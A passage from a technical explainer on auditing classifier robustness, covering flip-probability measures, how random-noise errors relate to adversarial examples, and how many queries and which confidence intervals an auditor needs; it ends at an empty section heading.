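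The next table uses their results for one type of network on CIFAR-10, with uniform changes of up to 0.03 (about 8 steps out of 255). The fourth column is the product of the second and third: the share of all test images that the network labels correctly and still labels correctly on at least 99% of draws. This share equals one minus the failure rate used by Bungert and colleagues.

| Training | Accuracy | Stable share of correct images | Correct and stable share of all images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
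|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 0% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 44.0% |

The hybrid method, which adapts adversarial training to random perturbations, and standard adversarial training have the best results in the third column. In the fourth, a network trained on randomly perturbed images does best and standard adversarial training does worst. The ranking in Robey and colleagues' results changes in the same way. Their method scores higher than DALE at the 1% tolerance, but dividing each score by the network's accuracy gives roughly 94% for their method and 98% for DALE.

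For larger perturbations, adversarial training does better whichever denominator is used. With changes of up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network keeps its correct label on 94.9% of draws, and the noise-trained one on 70.5%. Multiplying these figures by accuracy gives 79.5% and 66.4%. So Zhang and colleagues seem right about strong noise, but their general conclusion depends partly on leaving out the images that the adversarially trained network misclassifies.

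The benchmark's figures for generalisation, the drop from training images to test images, also seem to use all images. For adversarial training the drop is 11.4 points, and adding that to the reported test figure of 99.6% would give an impossible 111% on the training images. Because the drop is so large, an auditor has reason to avoid inputs that the developer used in training.

### Weighting bad cases more heavily

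Rice and colleagues interpolate without a tolerance. They start from a loss, a number that increases as the network gives the correct label a lower probability, and calculate its q-norm over random transformations of one input:

( average of loss^q )^(1/q)

This measure takes the q-norm of the loss over the draws for each input, then averages it over the inputs. With q = 1, the q-norm is the ordinary average loss. As q increases, high losses count for more, and the q-norm approaches the highest loss in the set. If the loss is 1 on 99% of draws and 10 on the other 1%, the q-norm is 1.09 for q = 1, 6.3 for q = 10 and 9.5 for q = 100.

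On CIFAR-10, with uniform changes of up to 0.03, they obtained these values (lower is better):

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.84 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 0.55 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
| Adversarial | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Adversarial training ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first at q = 100. Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's value is far below its loss under attack, so the damaging perturbations must be extremely rare among random draws.

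The gap is much smaller for mirroring, slight rotations, scaling and cropping, presumably because these transformations have only a few parameters. The ordinary network's value at q = 1,000 is 4.9, and the worst loss found during sampling is 5.6. In the same experiment, a network trained with random transformations does better than the ordinary network at every q, so the ranking does not always depend on the measure.

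For plain flips, the loss is either 0 or 1, and the q-norm for one input is p(x)^(1/q). This norm is 1/2, so the input counts as half a failure, when p(x) = 2^(−q). That is one flip in 1,024 draws for q = 10, and about 8 flips in 10³¹ draws for q = 100, which is too rare for random sampling to detect in practice.

With 500 random draws per image, Rice and colleagues got 1.15 for the ordinary network at q = 100. They got 2.72 when they concentrated the draws where the loss is high. This second method takes the logarithm of the loss, so it needs scores and does not work directly on plain labels, where the loss is zero whenever the label does not flip.

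Robey and colleagues object that q is hard to choose because it has no clear relation to any robustness property. The criticism is fair, since few people could say what they would lose by using q = 10 instead of q = 20, whereas a tolerance of 1% has a plain meaning.

A measure based on repeated attempts is easier to interpret. If someone tries k random transformations of x, the chance that at least one flips the label is 1 − (1 − p(x))^k. The average of this chance over inputs equals the flip probability when k = 1 and approaches the share of inputs with p(x) above zero as k grows. The worst-of-10 search of Engstrom and colleagues is a version of this measure that compares predictions with the correct labels.

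Their CIFAR-10 results also show that p(x) must vary a lot between images. Accuracy was 60.9% under one random rotation and shift, and 20.1% under the worst of ten draws. If every image had the same chance of failing, the worst-of-ten accuracy would be 0.609^10, or 0.7%.

All these measures average some function of p(x) over the inputs. Bungert and colleagues use this general form to study several of them together. The last column shows each measure applied to the three-bit example.

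| Measure | Contribution of one input | Copying scores worse than majority |
|---|---|---|
| Flip probability | p(x) | Never |
| At least one flip in k draws | 1 − (1 − p(x))^k | For k of 4 or more |
| q-norm | p(x)^(1/q) | For q above 2.4 |
| Capped cost | p(x)/α, at most 1 | For α below 4/9 |
| Share above a tolerance | 1 if p(x) > α, otherwise 0 | For α below 1/3 |
| Worst-case flip rate | 1 if any allowed change flips x | Always |

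### Which measure fits which risk

The choice of measure depends mainly on who or what picks the transformation. If an adversary does, the auditor should use the worst-case flip rate, because a fraudster needs only one successful form, however rarely it would occur at random. The network trained by Robey and colleagues labels 93.8% of images correctly under random perturbation but only 0.7% under attack, so an auditor can infer almost nothing about its security from its average accuracy.

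The worst-case flip rate can overstate the danger from an attacker with few attempts. If an insurer lets each applicant submit at most three forms, and applicants change them at random, the measure with k = 3 describes the risk better. However, an applicant who knows the cut-off may need only one attempt.

If the changes come from typing errors, poor lighting or background noise, multiplying the flip probability by the number of decisions gives the expected number of changed decisions. For the first insurer, a flip probability of 0.25% under uniform changes of up to 20 euros means about 500 changed decisions among 200,000 applications a year. None of the other measures gives this total directly. The total is only as realistic as the transformation distribution, and it doesn't distinguish between a thousand people with one changed decision each and ten people with a hundred each.

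The share above a tolerance is useful when it matters whether flips are spread across inputs or concentrated in a few. Suppose two speech recognisers both have an average flip probability of 1%. In the first, every recording has a 1% chance of flipping. In the second, 1% of the recordings flip every time and the rest never do. If those recordings belong to a few speakers with an unusual accent, the second system is practically unusable for them. The share of recordings whose flip probability p(x) is above one half is 0% for the first system and 1% for the second.

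Han and colleagues found such differences between groups of images. One CIFAR-10 network was much more robust to noise on frogs than on airplanes, and a network for clothing images was much more robust on sandals than on pullovers. The least robust images tended to show an object in a colour similar to its background. An overall share can hide differences between groups. If 1% of applicants exceed the tolerance and all of them belong to a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the share within that group is 10%. An audit should therefore report the share for each group as well as overall.

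A single tolerance ignores how far an input's p(x) is above or below it. At α = 10%, an input with a p(x) of 11% counts the same as one that always flips, and a developer can improve the score by moving inputs from 11% to 9%. Reporting several tolerances, as Robey and colleagues do with 10%, 5% and 1%, makes this harder to hide. Measuring against a tolerance also requires many draws for each input, while one draw per input is enough to estimate the average flip probability across inputs.

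## What average-case results imply about the worst case

Sampling random transformations usually takes much less computation than searching for the worst one, so an auditor would like to infer worst-case robustness from average-case results. This partly works with Gaussian noise. If noise changes the classifier's label for an image at a measurable rate, a far smaller deliberate change will usually change it too. But a classifier that makes no errors in a noise test can still misclassify slightly altered versions of the same images.

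### A flat boundary

A linear classifier with two labels has a flat boundary. If an input x lies at distance d from the boundary, the shortest change that flips its label is perpendicular to the boundary and has length d.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, and the label flips if it exceeds d. This gives the formula already used for the income rule:

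p(x) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

Suppose an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, with σ = 0.1 and d = 0.3. Noise flips the label with probability Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. The noise typically has length σ√n ≈ 5.5, where n is the number of values. Random noise about 18 times as long as d therefore almost never flips the label, while a chosen change of length 0.3 is enough to flip it. If that change is spread evenly over the image, it alters each value by about 1.4 steps out of 255.

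An auditor can measure p(x) but not d, so it helps to solve the equation for d, which gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(p(x)). The table applies this formula to an image with 3,072 values.

| Share of noisy copies that flip | Distance to the boundary | Distance at σ = 0.1 | Noise length divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 0.13 | 43 |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 0.23 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 0.31 | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 0.48 | 12 |
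| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 0.60 | 9 |

Reducing the rate of flips from 1% to one in a billion moves the boundary only 2.6 times further away. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate that even with very strong noise (σ = 0.6), the error rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than a distance of 5 away.

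With more than two labels, a noisy copy can cross several boundaries at once, so adding up the probabilities of crossing each boundary counts some copies more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this with a formula that also uses the angles between the boundaries. Without those angles, an auditor can still bound the distance to the nearest boundary. For ten labels and a flip rate of 1%, it is between 2.33σ and 3.06σ.

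The same geometry probably explains why the network trained by Robey and colleagues was accurate under random changes of up to 8 steps per value but almost always wrong under attack. If a flat boundary has no special relation to individual pixels, an attacker with the same 8-step limit can move the image towards it by about 77 standard deviations of the random noise in that direction, while the noise rarely moves it by more than three or four.

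### The square root of the dimension

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, express the gap between the average and worst cases as a ratio of lengths. They draw a random direction and measure how far the image has to move along it, forwards or backwards, before the label changes. In n dimensions, a random direction runs almost parallel to any given flat boundary, so a step of length 1 changes the distance to the boundary by only about 1/√n. If the boundary is a distance d away, reaching it takes a step of roughly d√n. The factor √n is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 400 for an ImageNet photograph. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, since half of all random directions need a step of more than 1.5 times d√n.

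Suppose an attacker can choose the best change, but only among combinations of k randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change of length about d√(n/k), where d is the length of the shortest change that alters the classifier's output and n is the number of input dimensions. When k is 1% of n, the required change is only about ten times the shortest one and may still be invisible. Noise that is mostly random and slightly adversarial is therefore much more dangerous than purely random noise.

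The result holds for a curved boundary only if the boundary is nearly flat over the distance that the noise travels. A boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about s²/(2R) over a sideways distance s. Here s is about d√n, so the bend is about nd²/(2R). This is small compared with d only if R is much larger than nd/2. For d = 0.3 and n = 3,072, nd/2 is 461, more than eight times the distance between an all-black and an all-white image. The theorem's condition is at least ten times stricter, and it applies to every point on the boundary between two labels, but not to the corners where several boundaries meet.

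This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, the effects on random noise partly cancel.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four image networks with 1,000 images each, for values of k from n/4 down to n/100. The average length an attacker needed was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. They illustrated fully random noise on only one photograph.

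Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) tested random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They fitted one constant in their formula on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, then used it unchanged to predict how much noise would change the label on 1.5% of random draws for VGG-19, an ImageNet network. On 200 photographs, the predictions were close for every type of uniform noise they tried. The formula also correctly predicted that most images keep their label when stored with very few brightness levels, such as 8 (3 bits).

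Average-case and worst-case results are sometimes close. Franceschi and colleagues point out that random noise is about as effective as an attack if a classifier uses only one pixel and the size of a change is measured by the largest alteration to any pixel. Similarly, the insurer's income rule uses only one number, so a random error of 1,000 euros is about as dangerous as a deliberate change of the same size. Gaussian noise also stops being harmless if most of it happens to point towards the decision boundary.

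### What noise errors imply for any classifier

Ford and colleagues add a result that holds for a boundary of any shape. Let E be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Assuming that noise does not change the correct label, an error on a noisy copy of a correctly classified image x is the same as a flip. Let m be the share of noisy copies of x that fall in E, with m below one half.

Now enlarge E to include every input within a distance r of it. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) traces to a proof by Sudakov and Tsirelson in 1974, limits how small the enlarged set can be:

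Pr[ a noisy copy lies within r of E ] ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(m) + r/σ )

The two sides are equal when E is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Of all the sets that noise hits with probability m, this one grows least when enlarged. The right side reaches one half when

r = −σΦ⁻¹(m)

so at least half of the noisy copies lie within that distance of an error. For m = 1% the distance is 2.33σ, the same as in the linear case. At σ = 0.1 it is 0.23, or about one step out of 255 for each pixel value.

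Concluding that some error lies within 2.33σ of the original image x requires the additional assumption that the boundary is roughly flat. If the boundary is curved, the nearest error can be much further away. Suppose a classifier labels everything correctly up to a distance of 5.71 from x and errs everywhere beyond it. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 values, about 1% of noisy copies land beyond that distance, yet the nearest error to x is 5.71 away, about 25 times further than 2.33σ, which is 0.23. The inequality still holds, because a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from x and so only about 0.17 from an error.

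The unconditional result can still be useful to an auditor, because some inputs are already noisy. If a camera's images of a scene at night vary by Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the classifier misclassifies 1% of them, then at least half of the images are within 2.33σ of one it misclassifies.

### Measured distances in real networks

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies got a wrong label, then used a gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the predicted 2.33σ, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. The plotted values are medians over groups of 50 images, so single images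 probably vary more.

Two images show how far the formula's estimate can be from the distance a search finds. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies "frog". The formula gives a distance of 0.115 (Ford and colleagues print 0.081), and the search found an error at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gives 0.246, and the search found a poodle error at 0.189. However, a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. An auditor who counts flips to only one wrong label can therefore badly overestimate the distance to the nearest failure.

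They also tested the isoperimetric bound by drawing 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, searching for the nearest error to each copy and taking the median distance. For all five networks, this median was close to the largest value the inequality allows. A search can overestimate the distance to the nearest error but not underestimate it, so the true medians may be further below the limit. Adversarial training increased the distances on CIFAR-10 mainly by making errors in noise rarer.

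The good fit for the original images is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from the design of neural networks. According to *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), the curvature of a boundary can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Newer measurements also show that real boundaries are not exactly flat. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 CIFAR-10 images and looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. They found 50 such directions per image, whereas a linear classifier with ten labels could have at most nine, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next.

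Paiton and colleagues found that the decision boundary curves much less along random directions than along adversarial ones, which may be why assuming a flat boundary predicts the effect of random noise so well. In ordinarily trained networks, the boundary near an image tends to bend away from it, as *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) also reported. Noise crosses such a boundary less often than it would cross a flat one at the same distance, so the flat-boundary formula overestimates the distance to the nearest failure. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

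Ford and colleagues report one clear exception to their pattern. An adversarially trained MNIST network withstood small changes to every pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Its boundary is far from flat, and it would do worse than the ordinary network in a noise test even though it is harder to attack with small changes.

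Ford and colleagues recommend testing defences under Gaussian noise. Several published defences against attacks had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradient search, and none of those that Ford and colleagues tested improved accuracy under noise. A noise test would have revealed the problem with little computation. Failure to improve under noise is a good reason to suspect a defence, but the MNIST network shows that it doesn't prove the defence is worthless.

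### When the test finds no errors

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 and none flips. If the true flip rate were 0.1%, the auditor would still see no flips 37% of the time, and a flat decision boundary would be only 0.31 from the image. Observing no flips gives an upper limit on the flip rate, but even if that limit were one in a billion, a flat boundary could be 0.60 away.

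If the decision boundary is not flat, average-case results may put no useful limit on the worst case. For example, if a classifier errs only inside a ball of radius 0.1 centred 0.2 from the image, an attacker needs a change of just over 0.1. The chance that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 lands in the ball is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰, so no feasible amount of sampling would find it. Randomized smoothing turns noisy samples into a guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier.

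Perfect ordinary accuracy does not rule out failures on nearby inputs. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes theoretical results in which even classifiers with no ordinary test errors have adversarial examples, purely because of how the classes are arranged in the input space.

The distance formula applies to each image separately, so an auditor needs p(x) for a sample of images, not just the average. Ford and colleagues computed per-image error rates for a CIFAR-10 network trained and tested on noise with σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1%. If the decision boundaries were flat, each of those images would have an error within a distance of 0.31.

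### Rotations and rewordings

The argument is more informative in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a distance of 2.33σ is tiny compared with the length of a typical noise vector. A rotation has only one parameter, its angle. Suppose an auditor draws angles from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and the label changes for 1% of the rotated copies. The isoperimetric inequality still applies, and it implies that at least half of the drawn angles are within 23 degrees of one that changes the label. But half of the drawn angles are within 7 degrees of zero, so 23 degrees is a large rotation by comparison, and the auditor learns almost nothing new from the result.

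Accuracy under random pixel noise does not measure robustness to rotation. All the rotated versions of a photograph form a single curve through the space of possible images, and random pixel noise has practically no chance of producing an image on that curve. A classifier could therefore do well on noisy images and fail on much of the curve, or the reverse. For example, training the MNIST network of Engstrom and colleagues against small pixel changes made it worse under rotations and shifts.

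Ford and colleagues saw the same thing with other corruptions. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 82.8% accurate under shot noise, a grainy noise typical of dim light, while an ordinary network was 59.3% accurate. The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one under the most severe loss of contrast (55.3% against 85.7%) and in the most severe fog (44.2% against 76.6%).

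Rewordings are even further from the Gaussian case. Text has no natural standard deviation, and a distance such as the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a sentence has changed. Similar inequalities exist for independent yes-or-no features, with the number of changed features as the distance, but the words in a sentence depend on each other, and a language model that generates rewordings does not change each word independently.

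If 1% of random rewordings flip the label of a given text, the classifier is not robust to every rewording of that text, and someone who tries rewordings at random will need about 100 attempts on average to find one that flips the label. That rate does not imply that a subtler rewording would also flip it.

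## Estimating the flip probability by random sampling

An auditor with black-box access can estimate the flip probability, μ(h), as follows:

1. Draw an input x from the input distribution.
2. Draw a transformation t from the transformation distribution and apply it to x.
3. Query the classifier with x and with t(x).
4. Record 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are n records, and average them.

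If 30 of 1,000 pairs flip, the estimate m is 3%. Ajarra and colleagues use this estimator as a baseline for their own method.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated audits equals μ(h), though a single estimate can be too high or too low. For a fixed input x, the record is 1 with probability p(x), so its expected value is p(x). Averaging p(x) over the input distribution gives μ(h) by definition, so each record has expected value μ(h), and so does the average of n records.

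### How many pairs

If the pairs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr[ |m − μ(h)| > ε ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This is the sample size of what Goldreich, in *A Sample of Samplers*, calls the naive sampler.

| Largest error, ε | Pairs at 95% confidence | Pairs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
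| 0.10 | 185 | 265 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |

Each pair takes two queries, so estimating the flip probability to within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 1,476 queries. Reducing the error by a factor of five requires 25 times as many pairs, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only 44% more.

The formula does not depend on the classifier, so the same 738 pairs are enough for an income rule with one feature and for a network with 3,072 pixel values as input.

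The number of draws needed depends on whether the draws are fully independent. Goldreich compares fully independent sampling with a sampler in which any two draws are independent but the whole set is not. The guarantee for that sampler needs 1/(4ε²δ) draws. For an error of 0.05, this is 2,000 draws at δ = 5% and 100,000 at δ = 0.1%, compared with 738 and 1,521 for fully independent draws. Goldreich studies the weaker kind of sampling because it uses far fewer random bits, but an auditor's main expense is queries, since random bits cost almost nothing.

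### When flips are few

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every flip probability μ, including 50%, where the records vary most. The standard deviation of the estimate is √(μ(1 − μ)/n). With 738 pairs, that is 1.8 percentage points if μ is 50% and 0.8 points if μ is 5%. An error bar of 5 points is therefore much wider than necessary for most classifiers that anyone would deploy.

The usual textbook alternative, the Wald interval, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard deviations. It fails when flips are rare. If the auditor sees no flips, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. For this reason, *CORE-RL* (2026), which estimates how often automated control policies fail under noise, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval instead.

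The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval comes directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the flip probability at which the auditor would have a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of flips or fewer, and its lower limit is the flip probability at which the auditor would have a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. The table compares the three 95% intervals for 1,000 pairs.

| Flips in 1,000 pairs | Hoeffding | Wald | Clopper–Pearson |
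|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 4.3% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 5 | 0% to 4.8% | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 50 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 500 | 45.7% to 54.3% | 46.9% to 53.1% | 46.9% to 53.1% |

Statisticians disagree about whether to use exact intervals like Clopper–Pearson. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the Wald interval's coverage is erratic far more often than textbooks suggest, but they recommend approximate replacements, such as the Wilson interval for small samples. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) explains the objection that exact 95% intervals tend to be wide and often contain the true value noticeably more than 95% of the time. However, they never contain it less than 95% of the time. An auditor who has promised a failure probability of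 at most δ should probably accept the extra width, which is small in absolute terms.

If the flip probability is μ, the chance of seeing no flips in n pairs is (1 − μ)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when μ is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper confidence limit when no flips are seen, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 pairs without a flip, the limit is 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 0.15% for the same 3,000 pairs.

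The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% at the upper end. The table's 0.37% for no flips comes from a two-sided interval, and the one-sided limit for 1,000 pairs would be 0.30%. The auditor should choose between them before seeing the results, because switching to the one-sided limit only when there are no flips can reduce coverage below 95%.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, seeing no side effects does not show that a treatment never causes them, and it also matters how thoroughly researchers looked. In a robustness audit, this means checking whether the transformations actually change the inputs. If a third of the random draws leave the input unchanged, 3,000 pairs without a flip contain only about 2,000 real tests. Showing that a flip probability is below one in a million this way would take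 three million pairs without a flip, unless the auditor uses special methods for rare flips.

### Several transformations of one input

Inputs are often scarcer than transformations. An auditor who has 200 old insurance applications could apply 50 random changes to each and obtain 10,000 pairs. The average is still unbiased, because every record has expected value μ(h). But the pairs are no longer independent, since many of the 50 changes flip the decision for an applicant close to the cut-off, while none flips it for an applicant far from it.

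The intra-input correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is the share of the records' variance that comes from differences in p(x) between inputs:

ρ = Var[p(x)] / ( μ(1 − μ) )

If every input has the same p(x), ρ is 0. If every p(x) is either 0 or 1, ρ is 1, and all 50 changes to an applicant give the same result. With k transformations per input, the variance of the estimate is

1 + (k − 1)ρ

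times the variance from the same number of independent pairs. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calls this factor the design effect. With k = 50 and ρ = 0.4 it is 20.6, so the 10,000 pairs are worth about 485 independent ones.

Adding more transformations per input soon helps very little. With 200 inputs and ρ = 0.4, two transformations per input give as much information as 286 independent pairs, ten give as much as 435, and no number gives more than 500. With 50 transformations per input, or 10,000 pairs, and an estimated flip probability of 10%, treating the pairs as independent gives an error bar of 0.6 percentage points, but the correct one is 2.7. Even a small correlation matters if k is large. In the example from the work on cluster trials, a correlation of 0.01 with 1,000 observations per cluster makes the standard error 3.3 times as large as it would be if the observations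 were independent.

The auditor can get a correct error bar without estimating ρ. One way is to calculate the share of flips for each input, then divide the standard deviation of these 200 shares by √200. Another is to resample the inputs many times, keeping all of each input's transformations with it, and see how much the average varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples questions together with their paraphrases in this way.

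Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much the correction matters on tests of language models. One of them, MGSM, contains 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, much like an audit with ten transformations per input. The correct standard error was 1.88 times the naive one, so the 2,500 answers were worth about 700 independent ones. For DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the factor was 3.05. These figures concern accuracy and not flips, but the arithmetic is the same. (*evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, attributes the factor of three to repeated sampling of the same item. Miller found it for different questions about one passage.)

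Evaluators often skip this correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing (2026), who found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

Reusing inputs saves some queries because the auditor needs the label of each original only once. Testing 50 changes to each of the 200 applications takes 10,200 queries. With a fresh input for every pair, the same number of queries would give 5,100 independent pairs, more than ten times the effective sample size of 485. If only the number of queries matters, the best number of transformations per input is roughly √((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about one for ρ = 0.4, three for ρ = 0.1 and ten for ρ = 0.01. More transformations per input make sense if inputs are hard to obtain, for example because a doctor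 has to write each one.

When a language model's answers vary between runs, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because doing so changes the model's behaviour. The auditor would then be measuring a different classifier from the one people use.

### Finding the inputs that flip often

Sampling one transformation per input is efficient for estimating the average flip probability, but it gives no information about how flips are distributed across inputs. For example, suppose every recording in the earlier speech recogniser has a p(x) of 1%. About 1% of the samples will be flips, which is the same result as when 1% of recordings always flip and the rest never do.

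The auditor can apply two independent transformations to each recording and count how often both flip the prediction. This happens for 1 recording in 10,000 with the first system and 1 in 100 with the second. Two draws per recording are enough to estimate how much p(x) varies, but estimating the share of inputs with p(x) above a tolerance α takes many more.

Suppose every input has a flip probability p(x) of 5% and the tolerance is 10%. No input exceeds the tolerance, so the true share is zero. If the auditor draws k transformations per input and counts the inputs on which more than 10% of the draws flip, some inputs will be counted by chance. The expected share is 8.6% with k = 10, 3.8% with k = 50 and 1.1% with k = 100. Testing more inputs reduces the random variation in this estimate but not its bias, which shrinks only with more draws per input.

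Checking a smaller tolerance takes more draws. Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image, which seems too few for their tolerance of 1%. An image passes if it fails on at most one of the 100 draws. An image that fails on 2% of perturbations, twice the tolerance, therefore still passes 40% of the time, and one that fails on 0.5% is wrongly rejected 9% of the time. These errors partly cancel in the overall share of images that pass, but they may not cancel equally for every network being compared.

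To estimate both figures, an auditor could test many inputs once or a few times each for μ(h), and test a random subset of them several hundred times each for the share above the tolerance.

### A limit on every general method

An auditor might hope to do better than random sampling by choosing queries cleverly. Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, proved that this is impossible in general, apart from a constant factor. They consider any method that estimates the average of an arbitrary function with values between 0 and 1. For ε up to 1/8, δ up to 1/6 and a large enough set of inputs, it needs at least

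(1/(4ε²)) · ln( 1/(8e√π·δ) )

queries. The result holds for yes-or-no functions, and for methods that use earlier answers to choose the next query.

The proof compares functions whose average is 1/2 + ε with functions whose average is 1/2 − ε. If a function is picked at random from either group, its ones are scattered randomly over the inputs, so it makes no difference which inputs the auditor checks, and only the number of ones among the answers is informative. For ε = 0.01, this is like telling a coin that lands heads 51% of the time from one that lands heads 49% of the time. Telling two such coins apart takes a number of tosses proportional to 1/ε².

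The constants in the theorem are weak. Since 8e√π is about 38.5, the lower bound is positive only if δ is below 2.6%, so it doesn't restrict an audit at 95% confidence. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 1%, the bound is 2,384 queries, while Hoeffding's formula gives 26,492. The ratio between the two falls towards 2 as δ shrinks. Goldreich conjectures that the lower bound can be raised. A direct calculation for the two coins gives about 6,800 tosses at 95% confidence, compared with Hoeffding's 18,445, so Hoeffding's number can be reduced by less than a factor of three in that case.

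A robustness audit averages a function that is 1 when a pair flips and 0 when it doesn't. Not every such function is always possible, but some transformations allow all of them. If t switches one particular yes-or-no feature, it divides the inputs into separate couples, and some classifier produces each possible pattern of flips over these couples. The limit therefore applies in full to this transformation. A method that needs fewer than the order of 1/ε² queries has to exploit something special about the classifier or the transformations. This includes the Fourier method of Ajarra and colleagues if, as they claim, it needs close to 1/ε queries.

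The limit applies to flip probabilities near one half, and other tasks require fewer pairs. In what Goldreich calls the "hitting problem", the auditor only has to find a single flip if the flip probability is at least ε, which takes a number of pairs proportional to 1/ε. For ε = 0.001, about 3,000 random pairs will contain a flip with 95% probability, whereas Hoeffding's formula requires 1.8 million pairs to estimate μ(h) to within 0.001.

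### Where the inputs come from

None of these intervals accounts for the error from sampling the wrong inputs. An auditor usually has a test set, a synthetic grid or records of actual use, and sampling from each estimates the flip probability over a different population of inputs.

An auditor can estimate the flip rate for a test set or for the larger population it came from. If the set has 1,000 items, each with only one possible transformation, such as mirroring, and the auditor tests them all, the flip rate on that set is known exactly. Any error bar then describes uncertainty about the population. Miller justifies this use of error bars by treating test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. It is often doubtful that a real test set resembles a random draw, since someone usually assembled it from whatever was available.

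An auditor who cares only about the set, and samples part of it without repeats, can use narrower intervals. If the auditor tests 738 of the 1,000 items, for example, the standard error is about half what it would be for an unlimited population. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) provides intervals for this case.

A synthetic grid gives equal weight to every combination of values, as in Rondina and colleagues' audit of car insurance quotes. It is easy to build and covers rare profiles, but it can badly misrepresent actual decisions. In a grid of whole-euro incomes from 0 to 99,999, only 0.04% of the points lie between 29,980 and 30,019 euros. On this grid, the insurer's rule would have a flip probability of 0.02% under changes of 20 euros, compared with 0.5% for the first insurer's applicants and 10% for the second's.

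Regulators and customers usually want to know how many real decisions a trivial change would alter, and records of actual use come closest to answering that. However, the company normally supplies these records and could choose which ones to include. The records also describe past applicants, and people who learn about a cut-off may adjust their figures to land just above it, which raises the flip probability.

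Mangal and colleagues expect that the true distribution will usually be unknown and suggest using a standard distribution instead, from which one can "still infer useful information". That seems right for comparing versions of one model, but the result gives little information about how many people a flaw affects. A more careful approach is to estimate an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) lists work on image classifiers that combines such a profile with a division of the input space into cells.

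### Reweighting and its cost

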